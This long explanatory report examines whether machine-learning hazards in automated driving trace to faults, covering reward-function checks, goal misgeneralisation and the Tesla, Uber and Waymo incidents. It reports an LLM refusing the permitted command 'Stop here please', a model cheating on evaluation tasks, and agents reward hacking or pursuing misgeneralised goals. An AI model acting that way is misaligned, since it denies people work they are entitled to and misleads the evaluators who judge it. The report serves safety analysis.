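| Did the designers tune the reward by trial and error? | Yes, in all 8 cases where the designers described their process |
| Does the publication leave out parts of the problem? | 9 of 10 do |

The remaining two checks look for outcomes that the reward function omits or counts twice.

A hint in a reward function rewards a way of driving instead of a result. One reward function takes off points for changing lanes, presumably because good drivers don't weave. This would also discourage a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

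The second check compares a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a trip that never starts. A reward function published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre and takes off 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a 1-kilometre trip, Knox and colleagues estimate 501 points for crashing halfway, 0 for staying parked and 1,003 for arriving. Arriving safely scores more than crashing because the car also earns points for the second half of the trip. But if the car cannot get past the halfway point without crashing, setting off still scores more than staying parked.

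These were research projects, mostly in simulators, and one was a racing game, where crashes hurt nobody. The scores also depend on assumptions about speed and route length. But anyone could have done this check with pen and paper before training began. For flaws of this kind, tracing the hazard to the reward function can prevent harm.

### How often the car may crash

Two of the nine reward functions rank the crash below staying parked. For these, Knox and colleagues ask how often a car may crash before the reward function favours leaving it parked. If a fraction $p$ of trips succeeds and the rest end in a crash halfway, the reward function is indifferent between driving and parking when

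$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

where $G$ is the total score of a trip.

One of the two functions is for a car that has to cross an intersection. It takes off 0.01 points for every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and it gives 1 point for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds and that a car that stays put runs into the time limit of 20 seconds. The three scores are then:

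- Success: 20 steps × −0.01 + 1 = 0.8
- Parked: 100 steps × −0.01 = −1
- Crash halfway: 10 steps × −0.01 − 10 = −10.1

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{-1 - (-10.1)}{0.8 - (-10.1)} = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835$$

The reward function therefore favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so that threshold is one crash every 0.11 kilometres.

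The other function is the strictest of the nine and allows about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States, who would therefore crash about once every 2,000 kilometres. To match that rate, the intersection reward would have to allow only about one crash per 100,000 crossings. Each crossing gains 1.8 points over staying parked, so the collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 points instead of 10. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a kilometre made up entirely of intersections is more dangerous than an average kilometre, but it is hardly 18,000 times more dangerous.

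Designers have a practical reason to set low penalties. A car that has just started to learn crashes constantly, and if it loses 180,000 points for each crash, it may learn to stay still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a car that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its true value, though either takes more work than setting the penalty to −10.

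Trial-and-error tuning may also explain why Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes. Designers train a car, watch what it does and adjust the reward until the behaviour looks acceptable, so they would notice a car that drives in circles to collect points. But this tunes the reward function to one learning algorithm and one length of training. The researchers suspect that designers usually train for longer once they have settled on a final version, which could bring out behaviour that nobody saw during tuning.

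### Why careful design cannot remove every flaw

The checks raise the question of whether a sufficiently careful designer could write a reward function that nothing can exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, answer it with a theorem. They call the function that the designers write the proxy, and the function that captures what they actually want the true reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and $J(\pi)$ is the average total score of policy $\pi$. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

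$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

In other words, the car can move from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, score better and drive worse.

The theorem covers all policies, including those that choose actions partly at random. A proxy is unhackable across all of them only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if either function gives every policy the same score.

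This is because a policy's score is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing in each situation. Suppose the true penalty for each second spent too close to another car is 6 points, but the designers wrote 5 and got everything else right. If driving too close for one more second lets the car cover 55 more metres, worth 5.5 points, the proxy rises by 5.5 − 5 = 0.5 points while the true reward falls by 6 − 5.5 = 0.5. When two weighted sums differ in more than scale, some trade like this raises one and lowers the other, and policies that mix actions at random can make it in arbitrarily small steps. Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered.

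This is a problem for the 2017 argument. If a fault in the reward function is any flaw that makes it hackable, then practically every reward function for driving has one, because nobody knows exactly how heavily to penalise a second spent too close. ISO's definition requires a fault to be an abnormal condition, and it is hard to call a flaw abnormal when it is this common. No amount of rigour in development will produce exactly the right weights either.

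The theorem does not show that the resulting harm is large. In the example, the car loses half a point, and a slightly wrong weight may never matter. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, and that people have usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice. They also cite an experimental study in which other researchers deliberately built imperfect proxies for nine settings, and optimising the proxy led to hacking in five of them.

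Finite sets of policies are an exception, because they always have an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. If a robot can clean three rooms that matter equally, a proxy that rewards cleaning only the first two is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only the first is hackable, because it ranks cleaning that room alone above cleaning the other two. The exception covers all deterministic policies in the finite environments that Skalse and colleagues study, so in principle it covers a car with frozen parameters. But it doesn't guarantee that the designers' own proxy is unhackable.

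A less strict definition is closer to what a safety engineer needs. According to *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that base policy, which rules out functions nobody would sensibly choose. By this definition, a cost of 5 instead of 6 is harmless unless the trained car drives worse overall than the people it replaces.

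*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a proof that, under the conditions of its main theorem, its method yields a reward function that is not hackable under this weaker definition. The definition makes the word "fault" usable again because it gives a norm that a reward function can violate. But to find out whether a reward function violates it, someone needs a way to judge the true quality of the driving, through feedback or tests.

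Skalse and colleagues recommend that developers treat reward learning as a way to obtain a policy in a controlled setting, and then validate the policy before deploying it. But a system can also game the score used in validation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it found that the measured time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was longer if tasks solved by cheating counted as successes than if they counted as failures. Evaluators therefore have to detect cheating and decide how to score it before they can interpret the result.

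### When the reward function is correct

In the examples so far, the reward function has been at least slightly wrong. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes failures in which it was right. In one experiment, the researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward in training as going to the coin.

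They call this goal misgeneralisation. In new conditions, the agent keeps its skills but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. For example, a car might train in a simulator where there is always another vehicle ahead, with a reward function that includes a large and correct penalty for running red lights. The car learns to stop when the vehicle ahead stops. The first time it is at the front of the queue, it drives through the red light. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with the reward function, which would pass all the checks that Knox and colleagues apply to the ranking of trips.

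Langosco and colleagues consider skilled pursuit of the wrong goal potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill. An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows why. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training a partner that knew the order led the way. Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it competently and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe its own past rewards. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. Standing still would have scored around 0, so the agent did more damage by following the wrong partner than by getting stuck.

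The problem also occurs in language models. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of requesting the values of two unknowns and then evaluating an expression. When they prompted it to evaluate 6 + 2, it generated a question about the value of 6. All ten examples were correct, but each included a question before the answer.

### Putting the blame on the training conditions

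Someone who thinks all such hazards come from faults could reply that the fault was in the training levels, which never showed the coin anywhere else. Salay and colleagues had already listed the training set as a place where faults specific to machine learning can occur. The experiments partly support this explanation. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often, and increasing that share improved its behaviour further.

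Shah and colleagues found a similar result in a small game in which an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on games of 25 steps, when monsters are nearly always around, kept collecting shields in longer games after it had destroyed all the monsters. An agent trained on games of 100 steps did not. The first agent had received points for apples and never for shields, so it had the information it needed, but it could score well without using it.

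But the missing variety is much easier to identify afterwards. The coin game comes from a set of environments that other researchers had designed to make agents generalise, with a newly generated layout for every level. By most standards, that training set is diverse, but it lacked one kind of variety. To ask for it, a developer would have had to suspect that the agent might confuse moving right with reaching the coin.

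In another experiment, it is unclear even in hindsight what was missing. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs, leaving out those where the red line was in its way. That is a failure only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and nothing in the training indicated which mattered.

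Chance can play a part as well. Shah and colleagues point out that two sets of parameters can do equally well in training and behave differently afterwards, and that the random numbers from which training starts help to decide which one results. Two training runs could therefore have the same code, reward function and data, and only one might produce a car that runs the red light. A fault in those shared conditions cannot explain the difference between the two cars. (In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the wrong goals were consistent across several random starts, so chance was not the main cause there.)

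For any harmful behaviour, some change to the reward, the data, the network or the length of training would have prevented it. A defender can therefore call the lack of that change a fault whenever the conditions allow a bad outcome, and it is hard to see what could count against this. The claim is then true by definition, as with the broad usage of "fault" in dependability research, so a carmaker cannot use it to judge whether following ISO 26262 is enough.

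A narrower claim is more useful because it can be tested and found wrong. An engineer can change a suspected cause, train again and see whether the behaviour goes away, as in the experiment with 2 per cent of random coins. In a related experiment, a mouse looked for cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the mouse learned to go to that corner. When Langosco and colleagues scattered the cheese over a larger region around the corner, the mouse improved, but it still relied partly on location until the region was quite large. An engineer could therefore meet a data requirement to "vary the position of the cheese" and still have a mouse that went to the corner.

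Such experiments are easy and safe to run in a video game. With a car, the first sign of a wrong goal may be an accident, and tracing the cause then protects only the people who encounter the next version. To find the cause earlier, someone has to think of the right test, such as putting the car at the front of the queue.

### Language models that take commands from drivers

Tracing is harder still when a carmaker did not train the model. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) assesses proposals to let large language models help control cars. A carmaker that uses such a model typically buys it from an AI company, with no say over its training data or reward function and usually no way to inspect them.

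Researchers from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover tested an open-source system called Talk2Drive. One program transcribes what the driver says, and a language model selects a script that operates the car. The researchers spoke 30 commands to the system with each of four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Opus 4.5. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo produced an apology and a message that it could not assist with that request. The other three models selected the command to stop.

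Feakins and colleagues attribute the refusal to a conflict between the model's general training, which can make it refuse too much, and the needs of a car. A chatbot that turns down an odd request does little harm, so its developers may have used a reward function that was sensible for a chatbot. The standards' definitions don't settle whether there is a fault and, if so, whether it belongs to the AI company or to the carmaker that put the model in a car.

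Another result is easier to trace. In Claude Opus 4.5's run, the transcription of "Slow down and move to the right lane" came out empty, and the model chose a lane change to the left. A component failed in an ordinary way, and nothing stopped the system from acting on an empty command. An engineer can find both problems without knowing how the model learned.

The test was small, and Feakins and colleagues present it as proof that such failures exist, not as an estimate of how common they are. The refusal happened only once, with by far the oldest of the four models. Delay was a more consistent problem. Even the fastest model took an average of 1.8 seconds to turn speech into a command, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 25 metres in that time. The slowest model once took 105 seconds.

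ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the refusal in principle, since it defines value alignment as behaviour that matches human values and the "expected human intent of the system". But according to Feakins and colleagues, it gives the subject "only a few short sections". They list five of its suggestions: adversarial testing, an ethical framework, value specification, reward modelling and robustness testing. For a bought-in language model, value specification mostly means telling the model in plain words how to behave, an approach they consider untested in safety-critical settings. Reward modelling, in which developers fit a reward function to people's judgements, is the suggestion closest to the 2017 argument, because a fault in the reward function would arise there. It is expensive and generally happens at the AI company, where the carmaker is usually not present to look for such a fault.

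## Can an automated system cause harm when nothing in it has failed?

A car that runs a red light does something its designers did not want. In Salay and colleagues' other example, by contrast, nothing malfunctions. The driver is complacent, and the harm comes from how the person and the automation act together, which makes it a behavioural hazard.

### What automation does to attention

Level 2 driver-assistance systems steer and control the car's speed, but the driver must still watch the road and take over when necessary. The driver's main job becomes monitoring a machine that seldom needs help. Drivers often lapse in this monitoring, which psychologists call automation complacency.

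The US National Transportation Safety Board summarises research on automation complacency in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Researchers have found complacency in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aircraft crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. Complacency is lower in simple tasks, and people are worse at noticing failures when the automation rarely fails. The summary supports the direction of these effects but doesn't give their size.

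There is a little evidence from cars. In a 2012 study, General Motors recorded how long drivers looked away from the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator that handles vehicle defects and recalls, cites the results in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017). Most glances lasted 3 seconds or less, whether the car controlled only its speed or also steered. Longer glances may have been slightly more frequent when the steering worked perfectly than when it was imperfect, as the complacency argument predicts.

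The size of the effect matters because better automation also gives drivers fewer chances to miss something. Suppose a car needs its driver once every 1,000 kilometres and the driver fails to respond once in 1,000 times, causing one crash per million kilometres. Engineers then improve the car so that it needs the driver only once every 10,000 kilometres. If the driver stays as alert as before, there is one crash per 10 million kilometres. But if the driver now fails to respond once in 50 times, there is one crash per 500,000 kilometres, twice the original rate. The tenfold improvement in the car makes driving safer only if the driver's lapses become less than ten times as likely.

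Salay and colleagues also expect drivers to lose skill, but this loss is harder to check against crashes. Investigators can measure how late a driver braked, but they usually can't tell whether the driver was out of practice or just not looking.

### How a slower driver changes the ASIL

Complacency also affects how engineers rate ordinary malfunctions under ISO 26262. Suppose a lane-centring system suddenly stops steering on a busy motorway. The malfunction can be fatal (S3) and driving on busy motorways is very common (E4), so its ASIL depends on how easily the driver can avoid the harm.

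The car is 1.8 metres wide and in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide. After the failure, it drifts sideways at half a metre per second. It reaches the lane marking after 1.8 seconds and hits a car in the middle of the next lane after 3.6 seconds. A driver with both hands on the wheel corrects the drift after 1 second, when the car has moved half a metre. A driver who starts a 3-second glance at a phone just as the failure happens, and then needs another second to react, corrects it after 4 seconds, which is too late to prevent the collision.

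The last column below shows how the rating affects the 2011 edition's advice on independent parallel redundancy, one of the error-handling mechanisms for software. The advice appears as Salay and colleagues reproduce it.

| Controllability | Sum with S3 and E4 | Level | Independent parallel redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 8 | ASIL B | No recommendation |
| C2 | 9 | ASIL C | Recommended |
| C3 | 10 | ASIL D | Highly recommended |

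Suppose the engineers test the system with volunteers who are new to it and watch the road closely. Nearly all of them correct the drift, so the engineers choose C1 and develop the system to ASIL B. A year later, customers have got used to the system and look away for seconds at a time. The right rating is now C3, which requires ASIL D, two levels higher, although nobody has changed the car. The original rating was wrong because it assumed that the system would not affect how alert drivers were.

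Engineers can account for this part of the behavioural hazard without changing the standard, by rating controllability for drivers who have used the system for months. ISO's assumption of an average driver in a fit state allows this, because the average driver of such a car may well be inattentive.

However, the correction only makes malfunctions rarer. If the lane-centring system works as specified and the car approaches a stationary lorry that the system was not designed to detect, there is no malfunction to rate. Developing the system to ASIL D would not make the driver look up, and if people monitor reliable machines less carefully, it could make the driver less likely to do so.

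### When inattention counts as misuse

ISO 26262 requires carmakers to mitigate foreseeable misuse, but its hazard analysis starts from malfunctions, so misuse matters mainly when it makes a malfunction more dangerous. The analysis has no obvious place for a driver who stops paying attention while the automated system works correctly.

ISO 21448 covers such misuse even when nothing has malfunctioned, but ISO excludes "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which it calls feature abuse.

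ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse but not abuse, and the line between the two is awkward for automated driving. A driver whose attention drifts after an hour on an empty motorway is probably misusing the system in a foreseeable way, so the standard applies. A driver who watches a television series at the wheel is deliberately and clearly violating the intended use, which the wording of the scope classes as abuse, even though a carmaker can foresee it just as easily.

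A driver who keeps watching the road but has become slow to take over is not misusing the system. To bring this case under ISO 21448, then, an engineer would have to call the system's dependence on a quick driver an insufficiency of specification. The definition probably allows this, but someone has to think of it, and the loss of skill may take months or years to appear. This loss of skill is the part of the behavioural hazard that the two standards cover least clearly.

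### Autopilot and the trailer in Florida

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The trailer should have been visible for at least seven seconds before the crash. The driver did not brake or steer, and the car's automatic emergency braking did not react.

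NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect or any incident in which the systems had failed to perform as designed. Tesla had designed its emergency braking for rear-end collisions, and none of the dozen carmakers NHTSA surveyed had designed theirs to brake for crossing traffic. The camera software classified vehicles using a large dataset of images of their rear ends, so it could not recognise the side of a trailer. This resembles the missing night-time images in the pedestrian example, but NHTSA treated it as a limit of the technology at the time.

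The remaining issue was the driver's inattention. Under US law, a vehicle can have a safety defect even if no part is broken. NHTSA cites a 1975 court decision that an unreasonable risk from "reasonably foreseeable" abuse by owners may be a safety defect. It therefore ordered Tesla to explain which kinds of misuse its engineers had considered. The engineers had considered drivers who were distracted, fell asleep or became incapacitated, and NHTSA judged that Tesla's countermeasures addressed the unreasonable risk.

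The main countermeasure was a sensor that detected hands on the steering wheel. When it detected none for some time, the car showed a visual alert. A chime followed 15 seconds later and a louder one 10 seconds after that, and after another 5 seconds the car began to slow. A driver could ignore the alerts for 30 seconds before the car slowed, travelling about a kilometre at the Florida car's set speed of 119 km/h. After the crash, Tesla changed the timing and added a lockout for drivers who did not respond adequately.

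NHTSA also found that crashes with airbag deployment per mile fell by almost 40 per cent after Tesla installed Autosteer. The figures cover all driving before and after the installation, with Autopilot on or off, so they do not show how safe the cars were while Autopilot was steering. They are therefore not strong evidence that the benefits of assistance outweigh the risks of complacency.

The NTSB's investigation of the same crash had a different emphasis. The agency included the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable cause, as it did for a January 2018 crash in Culver City, California. After the Florida investigation, it recommended that six carmakers develop better ways to sense whether a driver is paying attention.

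### Autopilot's recall

In a later investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, for reasons such as another driver being at fault or insufficient data. In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), it sorts the remaining 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path; in 145, the car lost grip on a slippery road; and in 111, the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer without meaning to.

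For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before impact:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 82 per cent of the 135 Autopilot crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA had found in 2017 that most incidents developed in under 3 or 4 seconds, and called distraction for more than 7 seconds uncommon. The samples differ, but the later figures suggest that long lapses of attention are common in these crashes.

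The figures do not measure how much Autopilot reduced drivers' attention, because they come only from crashes and leave out drivers who looked up in time to avoid one. NHTSA also points out that Tesla does not learn of every crash, so the true crash rate is uncertain.

The drivers had met Tesla's criteria for engagement, and crashes in which the driver took evasive action late or not at all occurred with every version of the hardware. The monitoring could therefore work by Tesla's criteria even when the driver was not paying attention.

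The crashes after an accidental override of Autosteer come closest to a hazard with neither malfunction nor misuse. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off, as Tesla intended, but the cruise control kept the car moving. A driver who didn't notice might expect the car to steer around the next bend. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than 5 seconds after the override. NHTSA attributes these crashes mainly to inattention combined with Autopilot's design, so some drivers were at least partly to blame, though accidentally turning the wheel is hardly misuse.

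On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall for about 2 million cars, covering all its models with any version of Autopilot, and stated that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA's closing report, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

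NHTSA based its judgement partly on a comparison with other carmakers. Tesla combined weak monitoring with a system that drivers could use very freely. Autopilot resisted a driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested paused their steering and resumed it automatically. The name "Autopilot" also suggested that the driver was not in control.

Under ISO's definitions, whether this counts as a fault depends on what Tesla intended the monitoring to do. It worked as intended if its purpose was to check for hands on the wheel and similar signs, but it failed if it was meant to keep drivers attentive. The design was abnormal by the norm that NHTSA's comparison supplies, but an engineer could not have found that norm in Tesla's specification.

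The fault-based reading does explain something here, because it predicts that stronger monitoring should reduce the crashes if weak monitoring caused them. Tesla's software update provides a test. According to Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, the update includes suspending drivers from Autosteer if they repeatedly fail to show that they are paying attention. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it opened a recall query, RQ24009, to assess whether the update works.

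NHTSA has since closed a separate investigation into Teslas that brake for no apparent reason, according to The BRAKE Report's *NHTSA closes Tesla phantom braking probe*. Unwanted braking is closer to a malfunction in ISO's sense. But that investigation was not about drivers' attention, so its closure does not settle whether the recall worked.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The road had street lights but no crosswalk where she was crossing.

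The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB reconstructed what followed from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
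| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but after each change the software treated her as a new object. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along it. None of these predictions fitted a person crossing from left to right.

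The software also had no provision for jaywalkers, since it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It might still have predicted her path from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the car to avoid it within the braking limits Uber had set. Uber had also programmed a 1-second delay before emergency braking so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. The operator received no alert when the delay began. When it ended, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard to soften an impact. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

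The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, the last time for about 5 seconds, starting 6 seconds before impact. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to begin a response that prevented the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars about five months earlier and rarely checked the videos of its operators.

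The car's system reported no sensor or system failure, and inspectors found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance. The NTSB, which does not assign blame, named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and precautions against complacency among the contributing factors. It described the software's weaknesses as "functional limitations".

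A fault-based reading explains much about the software. Discarding the earlier positions was a specific design decision that would predictably cause trouble whenever a crossing object's classification kept changing. Uber later changed the software to keep the positions and allow for jaywalking. The missing provision for jaywalkers fits ISO 21448's idea of an insufficient specification even better. Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, so it knew about a danger that its software did not account for.

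This explains why the car did not avoid the woman, but not why the operator failed to. Uber had planned for mistakes by the software and relied on the operator to correct them. Dependability research uses "fault" broadly enough to cover her lapse, but calling it a fault adds little to saying that she was not watching. The NTSB gave a more informative explanation when it called prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency and identified steps Uber could have taken against it.

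The crash is still weak evidence that a system can cause harm without misuse. The driver was streaming a show, which broke Uber's rules and which ISO 21448 might class as deliberate abuse. The standard also might not apply to the car, because it covers systems in series-production vehicles and this car was experimental.

### Waymo cars and school buses

Waymo's taxis have no driver who could become complacent, so they are a good test of whether automation alone can cause danger when no part is broken. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on too early.

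Waymo explained the behaviour in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Using the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus and should move on. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

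Here the manufacturer itself, Waymo, reported a defect, because passing a stopped school bus may increase the risk of a collision. It said the sensors for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional. In May 2026, Waymo filed another recall for similar behaviour (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). On faster roads, a car that detected a flooded lane it might not be able to cross could slow down without stopping.

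A fault-based reading works well for the August software. Traffic law sets a clear norm, the behaviour appeared with one release, and Waymo's engineers identified a cause they could change. They altered the software so that moving out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for the bus. The flaw in the priorities may have existed for some time without causing harm, like the stuck memory bit that has no effect until a particular distance occurs. Waymo did not state in its filing whether a trained model made the new predictions, so the case is better evidence about automated driving in general than about ML.

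But the repair did not end the incidents. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases, five of them after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of the cars in those five cases may still have had the old software.

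On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then prompted a remote-assistance worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

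These findings are preliminary, but the car apparently behaved correctly until a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. Calling that answer a fault does not explain why the worker gave it or why Waymo let one answer override a correct stop. The worker may have had a poor view of the bus or may have been careless, and each would need a different remedy. ISO 21448 covers remote assistance that can affect a vehicle's decisions and lead to a hazard, so engineers have reason to examine this exchange even if every component worked.

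The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the agency has added an incident from 25 March to its investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman wrote that the December recall had not fully solved the problem and that the final report would probably take 12 to 24 months.

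## Do fault-centred analyses find these hazards before release?

Engineers who analyse a car before release have to imagine what could go wrong, whereas the investigators of the Tesla, Uber and Waymo incidents already knew what had gone wrong. Under ISO 26262, the engineers start with the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA).

HARA has an advantage for machine learning because engineers can list what the vehicle might wrongly do without yet knowing why. "The car brakes hard for no reason" is a single hazard, whether the cause is a stuck bit, a corrupted message or a trained model that classifies a shadow as a pedestrian. The safety goal and its ASIL then apply to whatever could cause the braking.

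Engineers often draw up the list using a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which combines each function with guide words such as "none", "too much" and "too late". The car-technology site 42how applies this method to a braking system with four functions and concludes that failures of different functions can lead to the same hazard. Some combinations do not apply, since braking cannot fail in the "wrong direction".

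Such a list would cover even Salay and colleagues' example of a car that exploits flaws in its own sensors so that they don't register how close it is to the vehicle ahead. The hazard would be listed as "follows the vehicle ahead too closely", and engineers could set a safety goal against it without foreseeing the exploit.

### Where the list runs out

An emergency brake has one function, so a few guide words cover most of what it can do wrong. A self-driving car has to drive as a careful, law-abiding person would, and it can fail to do so in too many ways for a short list. The guide words do produce "moves off when it should stay put", which covers the Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. But HARA combines each malfunction with driving situations, and the engineers will consider a school bus only if someone thought to include one. Similarly, "does not brake for a pedestrian" is an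 obvious entry for the emergency brake, but engineers can write it without thinking of wheelchair users.

HARA can also miss hazards that arise when functions interact. When a Tesla driver turned the wheel too hard, Autosteer switched off and the cruise control kept the car moving, both as designed. Engineers who analyse the two as separate items, malfunction by malfunction, have no reason to record that combination, or to record driver complacency, which is not a malfunction of either item.

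Fault-centred analyses can also miss hazards because they start with departures from the intended behaviour. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that safety engineers must also look for harm that comes from the intent itself. In her example, the system requirement is that a self-driving car must get into the right lane for a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that cuts in sharply meets the first requirement but violates the second without malfunctioning.

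### Accidents without a failed part

Nancy Leveson of MIT built STPA on a different account of how accidents happen. FMEA and fault trees treat an accident as the end of a chain that begins when something fails. Her model, STAMP (system-theoretic accident model and processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe its three basic concepts:

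- Safety constraints, such as "the car must keep a minimum distance from pedestrians".
- Levels of control, at which one controller (a brake computer, a driver, a company's managers) enforces constraints on whatever is below it.
- Process models, meaning the picture each controller has of the thing it controls.

An accident happens when the controllers do not enforce the safety constraints. This can result from a broken part, an outside disturbance, or what *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA* (Sharma, Flores and colleagues, 2019) calls "unsafe interactions among non-failing (operational) components".

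The Uber crash fits this account well. The 1-second delay before emergency braking worked as programmed, and so did the rule that discarded an object's earlier positions. Together they caused the software to predict the woman's path wrongly and left too little time to act once the prediction was right. Asking how the delay timer might break would not have helped an engineer find this hazard.

If "fault" is used broadly, a wrong picture of the road is itself a fault, but Leveson's argument is mainly about where an analyst should look. An analyst who asks how each part could fail may never ask whether a correct command could come too late.

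### Two analyses of the same brake

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to a forward collision avoidance system. The system monitors the road with radar and a camera, and a collision controller estimates the probability of a crash and warns the driver. If the driver does not respond, a brake controller applies the brakes and an engine controller cuts the torque.

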